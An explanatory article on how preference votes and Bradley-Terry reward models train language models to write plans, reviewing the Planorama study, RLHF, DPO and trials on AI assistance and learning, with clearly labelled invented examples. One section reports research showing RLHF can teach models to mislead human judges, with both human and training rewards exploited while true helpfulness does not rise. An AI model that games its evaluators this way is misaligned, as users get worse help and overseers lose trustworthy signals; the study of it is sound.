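# Preference judgements that reward plans which really help people solve complex questions

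## Plans, preference votes and rewards

A plan is a sequence of steps that a language model writes and a person follows to answer a question or reach a goal. People ask for plans when they write code, check facts or organise their days, often because the model cannot finish the task on its own. To get better plans, developers commonly show people two plans for the same task, ask which one looks more helpful, and train the model to write more plans like the chosen one. This method assumes that people can tell whether a plan will help by reading it.

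### What a plan is, and how a correct one can fail

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had people carry out 600 plans written by language models. Following research on automated planning, they define a plan as a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to one where the goal conditions hold. In question answering, the initial state is the question, the actions are high-level steps, and the goal is to answer correctly and quickly.

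A plan cannot be checked directly against the truth, as an answer can, because its result also depends on the person who uses it. That person may misread a step, make an arithmetic mistake or skip a line. One plan correctly told users to multiply the number of letters in the name Jessica by a price, but a user counted six letters instead of seven and got 12 instead of 14. Another plan put two calculations in one sentence, and users took them for one. A plan's real help is therefore the improvement in what people achieve when they use it, which can be measured only from their results.

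A question from the same collection, slightly shortened, will serve as an example. Parker makes three bags of popcorn. In the first, 60 of 75 kernels pop; in the second, 42 of 50; in the third, 82 of 100. What is the average percentage of kernels that pop in a bag? Two rival plans, reworded:

- Plan A: add up the popped kernels from all the bags; add up all the kernels; divide the first total by the second and multiply by 100.
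- Plan B: work out the percentage for the first bag; do the same for the other two; add the three percentages; divide by 3.

Plan B gives 80%, 84% and 82%, which average exactly 82%. Plan A gives 184 divided by 225, or 81.78%. This differs from plan B's average because it gives more weight to the bigger bags, but it rounds to the same whole number. The answer key uses whole numbers, so a user of plan A has to remember to round. Balepur and colleagues record a user whose first attempt counted as wrong because they submitted 81.78 instead of 82.

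The figures in this example are invented. 60% of users reach the right answer with plan A and 80% with plan B. Of 100 judges who read both plans without trying either, 70 vote for plan A, which is shorter and needs only one division.

### From votes to scores

A preference vote is a judge's choice of the better of two plans, made before anyone has tried either. The judge may be the user, a paid annotator, an expert or another model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual interfaces. Some offer only a choice between the two responses, while others offer a five- or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers often reduce the scale ratings to a binary choice before training. Votes are popular because telling a good response from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Lambert also points out that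 the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

To turn votes into numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each plan a score r, and it sets the chance that plan A beats plan B to the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two plans have equal scores, each has a one-half chance of being preferred. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it. Inverting the formula recovers the difference from the vote as the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)).

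For the popcorn plans, the odds of a vote for A are 70 to 30, so the fitted score is higher for A by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. But the odds of success are 4 to 1 with plan B and 1.5 to 1 with plan A, so the log-odds of success are higher for B by ln(4/1.5), about 0.98. These two numbers measure different things, and one could choose another scale for success, but B would still be higher on any sensible scale.

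Nobody can collect votes on every plan a model might write, so developers train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a piece of text. For each pair of plans in the data, training minimises the loss −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ is the logistic function. For the popcorn pair, where A won 70 votes to 30, the average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when A scores 0.85 higher than the other plan. A reward model whose scores matched the log-odds of success would have a loss of about 1.0 on the same votes, so training on votes pushes the model away from the more useful scores.

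*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between scores matters, and the pairs are independent, with no effects from individual annotators. It adds that these assumptions often do not hold in practice.

A more basic difficulty is what a vote measures in the first place. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, treats each vote as the output of a judge with limited attention, and writes its log-odds as a sum:

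log-odds of the vote = default + attention × real difference in value

The default covers habits such as a taste for concise answers. The real difference is the one the judge would see after weighing all the relevant evidence. If we measure that difference in log-odds of success, many combinations of attention and default explain the popcorn votes. The same 70 votes could come from judges with an attention of 1 and a default of 1.83 in favour of A, an attention of 0.5 and a default of 1.34, or an attention of 0 and a default of 0.85. Xing proves that comparison data alone cannot in general separate value, attention and defaults.

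An even split of votes can therefore mean either that two plans are close in value or that the difference between them is large but hidden. Bradley-Terry scoring treats the plans as nearly equal in both cases. Plan A's weakness is hidden, because it shows only when somebody does the division and sees the decimals.

A good fit between Bradley-Terry scores and votes is no evidence that the scores measure how much plans help, because a steady preference for short or familiar formats also fits well. Bad votes do sometimes produce a bad fit. When voters' attention varies from pair to pair, their votes can form cycles that no set of scores reproduces. Xing finds such cycles, beyond sampling noise, in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare replies from two models.

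### From scores to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the scores to train a language model. Lambert describes three steps. First, the developer trains the language model to follow instructions. Second, the developer collects votes and trains a reward model on them. Third, the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores each one, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring text more likely.

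In the last step, training maximises the average score minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the output. They also restate the known result that, if training succeeds completely, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(score/β).

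Suppose the model only ever writes plan A or plan B, and at first writes them equally often, so that 70% of users succeed. A score lead of 0.85 multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.85/β), so a smaller β lets the model move further from the even split.

| β | Share of plan A after training on votes | Users who succeed | Users who would succeed if scores followed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 50% | 70% | 70% |
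| 1 | 70% | 66% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 63% | 78% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 60% | 80% |

The average score rises with each row of the table while the share of successful users falls, so a developer who watches only the score sees steady progress. The brake limits the damage but cannot reverse the direction of change, which depends only on which plan scores higher. A real model can write countless plans and will not simply repeat plan A. It will drift towards whatever plan A has in common with other winning plans, which may be only that they have few steps.

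Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. It has the same objective as RLHF and, in its standard form, uses the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so votes for the wrong plan distort training in the same way.

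Developers no longer rely on RLHF alone after a model's initial training on text. Lambert discusses it alongside a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the score. This works well when a model answers the popcorn question itself, because a program can check whether the answer is 82. Plans are harder to score this way because a person, or a model standing in for one, would first have to carry them out. Preference votes on plans therefore remain tempting even when the final answer is easy to check.

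### The true reward, the human reward and the training reward

So far, the word "reward" has covered several things. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. It distinguishes three quantities, and this distinction suits plans well.

The true reward, which they call the oracle reward, is what the developer wants. In their tasks it was correctness. For plans it is how much the plan really helps, and in the popcorn example B scores higher. The human reward is the judgement people give in practice, typically individually and under time pressure, and it favours A. The training reward is an automatic score that replaces the judges during training, because asking a person about every response would cost too much. A reward model usually supplies this score.

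The human reward diverges from the true reward at the time of voting because the judge has read the plans but not followed them, has limited time, and may be an annotator with different skills from the people who will use the plan. Lambert similarly describes RLHF as resting on a proxy objective, because developers trust that what labellers prefer in a controlled setting mirrors what users want later.

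The training reward diverges from the human reward later, when the reward model generalises from the votes. The reward model is trained on a limited number of pairs and reduces the disagreements of many judges to one number. It must also score plans unlike any in its data, and these become more common as training changes what the language model writes. For example, it might learn from the popcorn pair and similar pairs that fewer steps are better, and then give a high score to a two-step plan that every judge would reject.

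These gaps need different remedies. More votes help reduce the reward model's errors because they give a more precise estimate of what judges think. With 100 votes, a 95% confidence interval for the score difference on the popcorn pair runs from about 0.42 to 1.27; with 10,000 votes split in the same proportion, it narrows to between 0.80 and 0.89. The log-odds of success, at −0.98 on this scale, lie far outside both intervals, so collecting more votes does not correct the mismatch between what judges prefer and what helps people succeed.

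The usual test of a reward model misses the same problem. Developers test the model on votes held out of training, and a model that has learnt the judges' preference for short plans will predict those votes very well. Going back to the judges after training does not settle the matter either. Wen and colleagues point out that the human reward may be exploitable in much the same ways as the training reward learnt from it, so both can rise while the true reward does not.

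The obvious cure would be to replace votes with results, but results are harder to collect. Votes already cost money, and Lambert gives the example of a smaller data contract at roughly $500,000, with deliveries over about six weeks. But a single vote takes only as long as reading two plans, while a result requires somebody to do the task. Balepur and colleagues note that the same person cannot try both plans, because after the first they know the answer, so each plan needs its own group of users. By the usual statistical conventions (a 5% significance level and 80% power), telling a 60% success rate from an 80% one takes about 80 people per plan, and this compares only one pair of plans for one question.

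No developer can run a real trial for every pair of plans in a training set. Designers must therefore bring preference judgements closer to the true reward by choosing who judges, what the judges see before they decide, and which pairs to test in a real trial.

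## Measuring help by having people carry out the plans

### What counts as help

Researchers comparing two plans need to define success before the trial starts. A plan may help someone get the right answer, get it sooner, or learn enough to answer the next question alone. Accuracy and speed can be measured while the person is using the plan, but learning can be measured only afterwards, when the person works without one.

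These aims can conflict. Suppose users in the invented popcorn example take 40 seconds with plan A and 70 seconds with plan B. A developer who counts right answers would reward plan B, which leads to 80% right answers against 60% for plan A. One who counts right answers per minute of work would reward plan A, at 0.90 against 0.69. The choice depends on how much harm a mistake does, which is little in a practice quiz and a lot in a tax return.

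Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, measure performance as correct items per minute, which they call the reward rate. Their experiment shows that accuracy alone can miss differences in speed. They had 124 people put six objects in order from logical clues, first alone, then with some of them able to buy hints, then alone again. In the last phase, all the groups were about equally accurate, but people who had been able to buy cheap hints took 112 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 92 seconds for people who never had access to hints.

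A larger conflict arises between how well people do with help and how well they can do later without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) asked people to finish a game of Othello with a chat assistant, and then two similar games without it. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move each time, so it always had good advice to offer. Among the 97 people who finished all three games, those who scored higher with the assistant tended to score lower without it (rank correlation ρ = −0.307, p = 0.002). Of the 29 people counted as successful with the assistant, only 11 also succeeded without it, compared with 45 of the other 68.

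People who often asked for the next move tended to score higher with the assistant and lower without it. One player, who sent five messages, four of them just "now?", won the assisted game with 33 of the 64 discs but averaged 24 in the games that followed. Another, who never asked for a move and described the assistant as not helpful, lost the assisted game with 19 discs but then averaged 36, which tied for the best result in the study.

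All of these people chose how to use the assistant, so weak players may have asked it for more moves. That would raise their assisted scores and leave their unaided scores low, even if the assistant did them no harm. On average, people who had used it did about as well unaided as a comparison group of 100 who had never had it. The correlation therefore shows that assisted scores are a poor guide to who can manage alone, but not that the assistant did harm.

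Randomised trials give better evidence of harm. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high school students practising maths problems. The control group had only their books and notes, a second group used an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, and a third used a version instructed to protect learning, mainly by giving hints instead of answers. During practice, the ordinary chat group scored 48% higher than the control group and the hint group 127% higher. When the students later worked without any help, the ordinary chat group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the hint group did about as well as the control group.

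Dolan (2026) explains in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* that the researchers also gave the hint version the correct solutions, while the ordinary version was right only 51% of the time. Some of the harm could therefore come from wrong answers. Dolan also reports that students in the ordinary chat group thought they had learnt as much as their peers, and that the hint group overestimated how well they had done. Asking students what they had learnt would therefore have missed the effect.

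In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave their assistant the solution to every problem to prevent wrong answers. Participants practised fractions, and those with the assistant lost it without warning before the final problems. In the first experiment, they solved 57% of those problems, against 74% in the control group. Part of this gap may come from excluding participants who solved too few practice problems, since weak participants could pass that test by copying the assistant's answers. A second experiment used an unaided pretest instead, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77% but remained statistically significant. Wrong answers from the assistant are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the lower scores.

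In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and people who had asked for hints solved 76%. This fits the idea that copying answers causes the harm, but again the participants had chosen how to use the assistant.

Using AI can also reduce learning without saving much time. In a trial by Shen and Tamkin, summarised in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), 52 software developers did a learning task with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later unaided test and did not finish the task significantly faster.

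Other evidence points the opposite way. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.28 and 0.21 standard deviations). Both groups spent about the same time on the task, but the students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Those who had AI do the writing for them submitted better essays at first, but had lost this advantage a week later.

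Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews these and similar trials and concludes that the effects on unaided ability range from clearly negative to clearly positive. The outcome seems to depend on whether people do the thinking themselves. Fan considers this a strong candidate explanation but not yet established, because the experimenters assigned the tools at random but let people choose how to use them.

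These trials tested chat assistants, not written plans. A plan that withholds the answers is more like a hint than a solution, because it leaves the arithmetic or searching to the user. But it still does the planning, so a user could follow plan B to 82% without seeing why adding up all the kernels gives a different result. A developer who cares about learning can test for it by giving each user, without a plan, a new question of the same kind, such as one about the average pass rate of three classes of different sizes.

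### The Planorama procedure

Balepur and colleagues define help as accuracy and speed with the plan in hand. They built an interface, Planorama, to measure both.

Balepur and colleagues began with 300 questions. Half were maths word problems from the GSM8K collection, and half were trivia questions that need several facts, nearly all from the MQuAKE collection. Every question has a known answer, so software can check the result. To find difficult questions, they kept only those that GPT-4o got wrong without a plan. Many of these were hard only because the wording was ambiguous or the answer key was wrong, so they reviewed and corrected the whole set twice. They also dropped any question for which either plan had only one step, since such questions hardly need one.

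GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen2 72B and Llama 3 405B each wrote both plans for about a quarter of the questions. They were instructed to vary the detail, number of steps and strategy, because users can give clearer feedback on two plans that differ. They were also instructed never to reveal the final answer or any intermediate one. Otherwise users could copy the answer, and the trial would measure the model's knowledge instead of how well the plan guided a person. All four models date from 2024, so the results are better evidence of how people judge and follow plans than of the quality of plans that newer models write.

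Two-thirds of the users voted before they started. They saw the question and both plans, in random order, and picked the plan they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or marked a tie. The vote has to come first because afterwards the user knows how one of the plans turned out. But comparing two plans might itself make the question easier. The other third of the users, who did not vote, provide a check on this. They could switch plans partway through but rarely did. Those who stayed with their plan were about as accurate and as fast as the voters, so voting seems to have made little difference to the results.

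Planorama then gave each user one of the two plans at random, whichever they had voted for. This is the most important choice in the design, because if people used the plan they had picked, the results would also depend on who picks which plan. The next table splits the invented popcorn figures by skill, with half the users in each group.

| | Skilled users | Less skilled users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
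| Succeed with plan A | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Succeed with plan B | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Choose plan A | 100% | 40% | 70% |

Plan B is better for both skilled and less skilled users. But suppose 100 people each use the plan they chose. Seventy choose plan A, including 50 skilled users, and 51 of them (73%) succeed. The other 30, all less skilled, choose plan B, and 65% of them succeed. Plan A then wrongly appears better. Random assignment prevents this, because skilled users are equally likely to get either plan.

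The user sees only the first step of the plan, and each later step appears once they finish the one before. They can also type in an intermediate answer at each step. Balepur and colleagues chose this format to reduce mental load. They encouraged intermediate answers because earlier research suggests that giving them improves problem solving, and because the answers record where a user went wrong. However, the format is less like ordinary use, where a chatbot normally shows the whole plan and the user can look ahead.

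Users answering maths questions have a basic calculator, and those answering trivia questions have a web search that returns Wikipedia pages. Without these tools, many people would fail because they lacked the arithmetic skills or knowledge, whichever plan they had. The researchers checked that Wikipedia contains the information needed to answer each trivia question.

A user who submits a wrong answer can try again until 180 seconds have passed, but only the first attempt counts towards accuracy, so repeated guessing cannot improve a plan's record. For example, the user who failed to round the popcorn answer corrected it on the next attempt, but the answer still counted as wrong. Planorama also records how many seconds each person takes. The time limit keeps the cost of each trial predictable. It also protected paid users, who received a dollar per question, by ensuring that they earned at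 least $20 an hour.

People who do not read the plans would add noise to both the votes and the results. Planorama therefore includes two comparisons in which one plan is clearly wrong, and two plans in which a step asks the user to retype some text. Balepur and colleagues removed the seven users who failed these checks. The 12 most accurate and fastest users each won an extra $50, which gave everyone a reason to try.

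Users may also skip a question or write their own plan, so people who dislike the assigned plan can opt out openly instead of pretending to follow it. Balepur and colleagues excluded the self-written plans when comparing the two model-written plans, and used them as a baseline. Both the better and the worse plan of a pair often gave more accurate and faster results than the users' own plans.

That baseline is weaker evidence than the comparison between two assigned plans, because people chose it themselves instead of being assigned to it at random. The researchers suggest that people who wrote their own plans were probably self-confident. The comparison understates how much the model-written plans help if these people were also more skilled than average, and overstates it if they opted out mainly on the questions they found hardest. A developer could measure how much a plan helps compared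 with nothing by giving some randomly chosen users no plan.

The 126 users, recruited from university courses and online forums, carried out plans 4,388 times and made 5,584 comparisons. The study cost about $4,000, or roughly 91 cents per execution, including the comparisons. Repeating it would cost more, because some of the students worked for course credit instead of money.

### Separating the plan from the person

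Random assignment makes the users of two plans comparable on average. But each plan had only about seven users, so one plan in a pair can easily get the stronger users by chance.

Balepur and colleagues therefore use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items at the same time. Here, an item is a question paired with one of its plans. Most people answered many questions, so their results on other questions show how skilled they are. A strong user's success then counts for less, as does a weak user's failure.

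The chance that a user answers correctly follows a logistic curve:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

In this formula, θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with this plan, and γ is the discrimination, which sets how sharply success depends on skill. For example, if two plans have a discrimination of 1 and difficulties of −0.5 and 0.5, a user with a skill of 0.5 succeeds 73% of the time with the first plan and 50% with the second. A weaker user, with a skill of −0.5, succeeds 50% of the time with the first and 27% with the second.

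Now suppose that only the weaker user tries the easier plan and only the stronger user tries the harder one. Both users succeed half the time, so a plain average shows no difference between the plans. The formula can recover the difference if the users' results on other questions show who is stronger. Both plans address the same question, so the gap between their difficulties reflects the plans and not the question. The outcome label marks the plan with the lower difficulty as the one that helped more.

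Speed enters through a second formula. The logarithm of the time t that a user takes follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

ln t ~ Normal(μ, σ²), where μ = μ₀ + γ_time(β_time − θ)

The baseline μ₀ sets the typical time, and a harder plan or a less skilled user raises the expected time. Balepur and colleagues expected μ₀ to be around 3.5, or 33 seconds. With that baseline and a time discrimination of 0.5, the user with a skill of 0.5 would typically take 20 seconds when β_time is −0.5 and 33 seconds when it is 0.5. Using the logarithm of time makes a doubling from 20 to 40 seconds count the same as one from 60 to 120, and reduces the influence of a few very slow users.

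The time formula uses only correct answers because the time spent on a failed attempt is hard to interpret. A person who fails after two minutes may have found the plan confusing, or engaging enough to keep going. Plans that many people fail with therefore have less data on speed.

Both formulas depend on a single underlying difficulty, β. For accuracy, the analysis multiplies β by a positive slope and adds a constant (β_acc = m·β + b), and it does the same for time with a separate slope and constant. The data determine the slopes and constants, and therefore how much a gain in speed counts against a loss of accuracy. This is convenient, but nobody has decided that the trade-off is right for the task. A developer with a clear priority can use a simpler rule, such as comparing accuracy first and using time only to break ties. Balepur and colleagues tried this rule, accuracy alone and time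 alone, and reached the same overall conclusion about votes each time.

Labelling plans by difficulty alone can also hide which users benefit. Suppose plan X has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, while plan Y has a difficulty of 0.3 and a discrimination of 0.5. Plan X is labelled the better plan because its difficulty is lower. A user with a skill of 1 succeeds 88% of the time with plan X and 59% with plan Y, but a user with a skill of −1 succeeds only 12% of the time with plan X and 34% with plan Y. Something similar may occur in the real data. The maths plans with high discrimination tended to be longer, and the trivia plans with high discrimination tended to have unusual or complicated steps, which Balepur and colleagues think only stronger users could handle. The developer of a product that mostly serves beginners should compare success rates at the beginners' level of skill.

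Balepur and colleagues' assumptions for the analysis also allow negative discrimination, which would reverse the meaning of difficulty for any plan that had it. Anyone who reuses the method should restrict discrimination to positive values.

Balepur and colleagues ran several checks on the analysis. It predicted the data less well when they left out users' skill, which supports adjusting for it. When they fitted it to the first 80% of each user's history and tested it on the rest, the fit was only about 5% worse for accuracy but about 75% worse for time. They also ran the estimation five times in parallel, and all five runs agreed on the better plan in every pair. This shows that the calculation is stable, but not that the labels are right, because all five runs used the same few results per plan and would agree just as well on a label produced by luck.

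Users also became faster and more accurate as they answered more questions, and the more skilled users tended to answer more. Balepur and colleagues see this as a sign that people improve with practice, but more capable people may have stayed longer. Since users had a plan for nearly every question, the trend also does not show whether they could do better without one.

### How many people a verdict takes

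To tell two success rates p₁ and p₂ apart, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of executions per plan is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For success rates of 80% and 70%, this gives 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 executions per plan. Planorama had 4,388 executions for 600 plans, or about seven each. (An appendix to the study gives somewhat higher averages, 8.99 for maths and 7.86 for trivia, which do not match the total but do not change the argument.)

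The table shows the sample sizes for three true gaps and what would happen with seven users per plan, calculated from the binomial distribution.

| True success rates | Executions needed per plan | With seven each: better plan ahead | Tie | Worse plan ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | about 80 | 71% | 16% | 13% |
| 80% and 70% | about 290 | 55% | 22% | 22% |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,090 | 46% | 25% | 29% |

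When the real gap is 10 points, the worse plan comes out ahead more than a fifth of the time. Even if two plans both have a true success rate of 70%, their observed rates will differ by chance by 19 points on average when seven people try each. Sorting pairs of identical plans into better and worse by users' results would therefore produce a clear difference between the two groups. This weakens one argument by Balepur and colleagues, who sorted their pairs this way and took the clear difference as a sign that plans differ in how much they help.

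Adjusting for skill gets more information from each execution, and so does recording how long it takes. Detecting a difference in time often requires fewer people than detecting one in accuracy. If one plan is 20% faster than another, and the logarithm of the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, detecting the difference would require about 80 correct answers per plan. This is far fewer than 290, but still more than ten times what Planorama had for each plan.

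Tests of learning need larger samples. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the loss in unaided performance was 0.20 standard deviations. A developer would need about 390 people per plan to detect a difference of that size between two plans, and each person would have to answer an extra question without help.

Even with few executions per plan, the data can support conclusions about plans in general, because random errors on single plans largely cancel out when many plans are compared. For example, a researcher could divide the 4,388 executions into two equal groups by some feature of the plan, such as its length, and compare the success rates. If the executions were independent, this comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4 percentage points. The real precision is lower, because each user contributed about 35 executions on average and each question appears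 many times.

Random errors do not cancel out in the same way when researchers count how often votes pick the plan with the better label. With 300 pairs, the margin of error on that share is small enough to be useful, at about 6 percentage points either way, but mistakes in the labels pull the share towards 50% however many pairs are used. If every true gap were 10 points, and the labels came from the first-try results of seven users per plan with ties broken at random, a judge who always chose the truly better plan would agree with the labels only about 66% of the time. Any comparison of votes with outcomes has to allow for this ceiling. The time data and the adjustment for skill should raise it, and larger gaps would raise it further.

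A firm verdict on a single pair of plans is expensive but feasible. At a dollar per question, 290 executions of each plan cost $580. Doing this for all 300 pairs would cost $174,000, about a third of the price of the smaller data contract in Lambert's example. The same money could pay for seven executions per plan on more than 12,000 pairs. A developer choosing between two particular plans needs many people on that pair, but testing many pairs with a few people on each is more useful for learning whether short plans help or whether votes can be trusted.

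## How well preference votes predict help

### Majority votes against outcome labels

Balepur and colleagues compared people's votes with the outcome labels for all 300 of their pairs of plans. The majority vote picked the more helpful plan in 52.0% of the maths pairs and 55.7% of the trivia pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

When the votes on a pair split evenly, the pair counted as half right, the average score for a coin toss. Balepur and colleagues kept these pairs so that they could score every kind of judge on the same questions. They report 129 pairs in which most users preferred the less helpful plan. Together with the two percentages, this implies 152 correct majorities and 19 ties. Leaving out the ties would make little difference, giving 54%.

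For the maths and trivia pairs combined, agreement is 53.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 59%. The users may have been no better than chance at picking the better plan, or slightly better.

The votes were not random, however. When Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-4o which plan would help users more, it agreed with most users on 67% of the maths pairs and 69% of the trivia pairs, whereas two judges who were both guessing would agree on only half. The users and the model must have reacted to some of the same features of the plans, but those features had little connection with whether the plans helped.

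The next table shows how often the majority vote agreed with four versions of the outcome label. The figures come from an appendix to the study, and the first row differs slightly from the main results.

| Basis of the outcome label | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and time, adjusted for skill | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Accuracy alone | 49.7% | 53.0% |
| Time alone | 61.3% | 56.3% |
| Accuracy first, time to break ties | 50.0% | 53.7% |

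Balepur and colleagues conclude that votes fail on every one of these definitions, which is a little too strong for speed in maths. Guessing would produce a result as far from 50% as 61.3% less than once in a hundred tries, although one such result is less surprising in a table of eight figures. The result is also plausible, because a reader can see that one plan is shorter and involves less work, as most voters do with plan A in the popcorn example, but cannot easily see where people will make mistakes. Votes on the maths plans seem to have predicted speed to some extent and accuracy hardly at all.

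### Whether people can tell what helps them personally

A majority vote can be wrong even when many voters choose well for themselves, because different plans may suit different people. If this explained the poor agreement, developers could fix it by learning each user's preferences separately.

Planorama assigned the plans at random, so about half of the voters worked with the plan they had preferred and half with the other one. If people can tell what helps them, those with their preferred plan should do better. Balepur and colleagues found that both groups were about equally accurate and fast, so personal taste does not explain why the votes predicted help so poorly.

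In the popcorn example, all 50 skilled users prefer plan A, although they succeed 90% of the time with it and 95% of the time with plan B. The 50 less skilled users succeed 30% of the time with plan A and 65% of the time with plan B; 20 of them prefer A and 30 prefer B. Overall, users succeed 70.5% of the time with the plan they prefer and 69.5% of the time with the other. The test would find almost no difference, even though 70 of the 100 users chose the plan that was worse for them. This is because the 30 who chose well each raised their chance of success by 35 percentage points, while 50 of the other 70 lowered theirs by only 5.

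A developer can also use these percentages to see how much letting people choose helps. Of the popcorn users, 70.5% succeed when they choose their own plan, compared with 70% when plans are assigned at random and 80% when everyone gets plan B.

The test pools results from all the pairs, so it does not require a reliable label for any single pair, but it can still miss small effects. If the voters supplied two-thirds of the 4,388 executions, each subject had about 730 executions with the preferred plan and as many with the other. At a success rate of about 85%, close to what the study recorded, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 percentage points in one subject, or just under 4 points in both combined. It would probably miss a smaller benefit from choosing the preferred plan.

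### How noisy labels limit the result

If every true gap were 10 points, a perfect judge would match only about 66% of the labels with about seven executions per plan, and 68% with nine. The agreement figures of 52.0% and 55.7% therefore look less bad than they would if the maximum were 100%.

A short calculation, which is not in the study, shows how much this matters. Let c be the share of labels that are right, and q the share of pairs in which the majority vote picks the truly better plan. The vote agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong. If errors in the labels are unrelated to the votes, then

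agreement = q × c + (1 − q) × (1 − c)

The table solves this for q, using the combined agreement of 53.8%.

| Labels that are right | Votes for the truly better plan | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54% | 48% to 59% |
| 90% | 55% | 48% to 62% |
| 75% | 58% | 47% to 69% |
| 66% | 62% | 45% to 79% |

The study can rule out less as the labels get worse. In the last row, the majority could be picking the better plan almost four times in five.

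The test of individual choices makes that unlikely. Suppose the true gap is always 10 points and people pick the better plan 79% of the time. Users given their preferred plan would then succeed about 6 points more often than users given the other plan, and the test would probably have detected that. If people pick the better plan 62% of the time, the advantage shrinks to about 2 points, which the test could easily miss. This comparison is rough, because a majority can be more accurate than the individual votes behind it, but the two results suggest that the votes were at best a weak guide to the better plan.

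Nobody knows how large the true gaps are, so it is hard to tell which row of the table applies. Still, the labels contain some real information. Balepur and colleagues also had GPT-4o carry out the plans with a calculator and a search tool, and the plan that worked better for the model matched the label from human users in 62.7% of the trivia pairs. If the labels were purely random, they would match that often only by luck.

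Another researcher could test how reliable the labels are by randomly splitting each plan's users into two groups, labelling every pair of plans once using each group's data, and counting how often the two labels agree. This would not require new users because Balepur and colleagues have released their data.

The votes are also noisy. Each pair had at least nine votes on average, and if 60% of all users favour one plan, a panel of nine will still give the other a majority about 27% of the time. More votes would make the majority more stable, but would improve agreement with the labels only where most users favour the better plan.

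### Liking and success in other tasks

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar mismatch among programmers. In *The RealHumanEval*, they gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked alone, while others had either a chat assistant or an autocomplete tool, which suggests code as the programmer types. Each assisted programmer used one of seven models. Automatic tests checked the finished code, and the software recorded how long each task took and how often programmers accepted a suggestion.

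Programmers without a model took 400 seconds per task on average. Those with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less, those with CodeLlama-34b took 64 seconds less, and those with the smaller CodeLlama-7b took 10 seconds more. Although programmers were faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b, they accepted a smaller share of its autocomplete suggestions (5% against 9%) and rated it less helpful (3.3 out of 10 against 4.19).

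The evidence for this reversal is weak. Most groups had only 25 to 35 people, and neither the gap between 5% and 9% (p = 0.19) nor the saving of 64 seconds (p = 0.12) is statistically significant. The chat versions provide somewhat better evidence. People using CodeLlama-34b finished tasks 22.8% faster than people using CodeLlama-7b, with a confidence interval from 2.8% to 38.7%, yet they copied code from slightly fewer of its messages. But GPT-3.5 had the highest acceptance rate and also saved the most time. The study shows that how much programmers liked a tool did not reliably predict how much it sped them up, but it does not show that they generally prefer the less useful tool.

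Programmers' opinions of an assistant did not always match how well they worked with it. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the CodeLlama-7b and GPT-3.5 versions. Its users complained about the delay, but Mozannar and colleagues found no significant effect on the users' performance. Programmers also rated chat as clearly more helpful than autocomplete, although chat and autocomplete users performed about equally well with the same underlying model.

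Mozannar and colleagues did find a measure of behaviour that matched the time savings better. They checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Programmers kept suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. Accepting a suggestion takes one keystroke, and programmers often do it just to see the code formatted before deleting it, but they have more reason to keep a suggestion if it works. A developer of a planning tool could similarly record whether users follow a plan to the end or abandon it, but would need to test whether this measure predicts success.

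The programmers gave their ratings after using the model, whereas the Planorama users voted before trying either plan. But people can't tell from using one assistant how fast they would have been with another.

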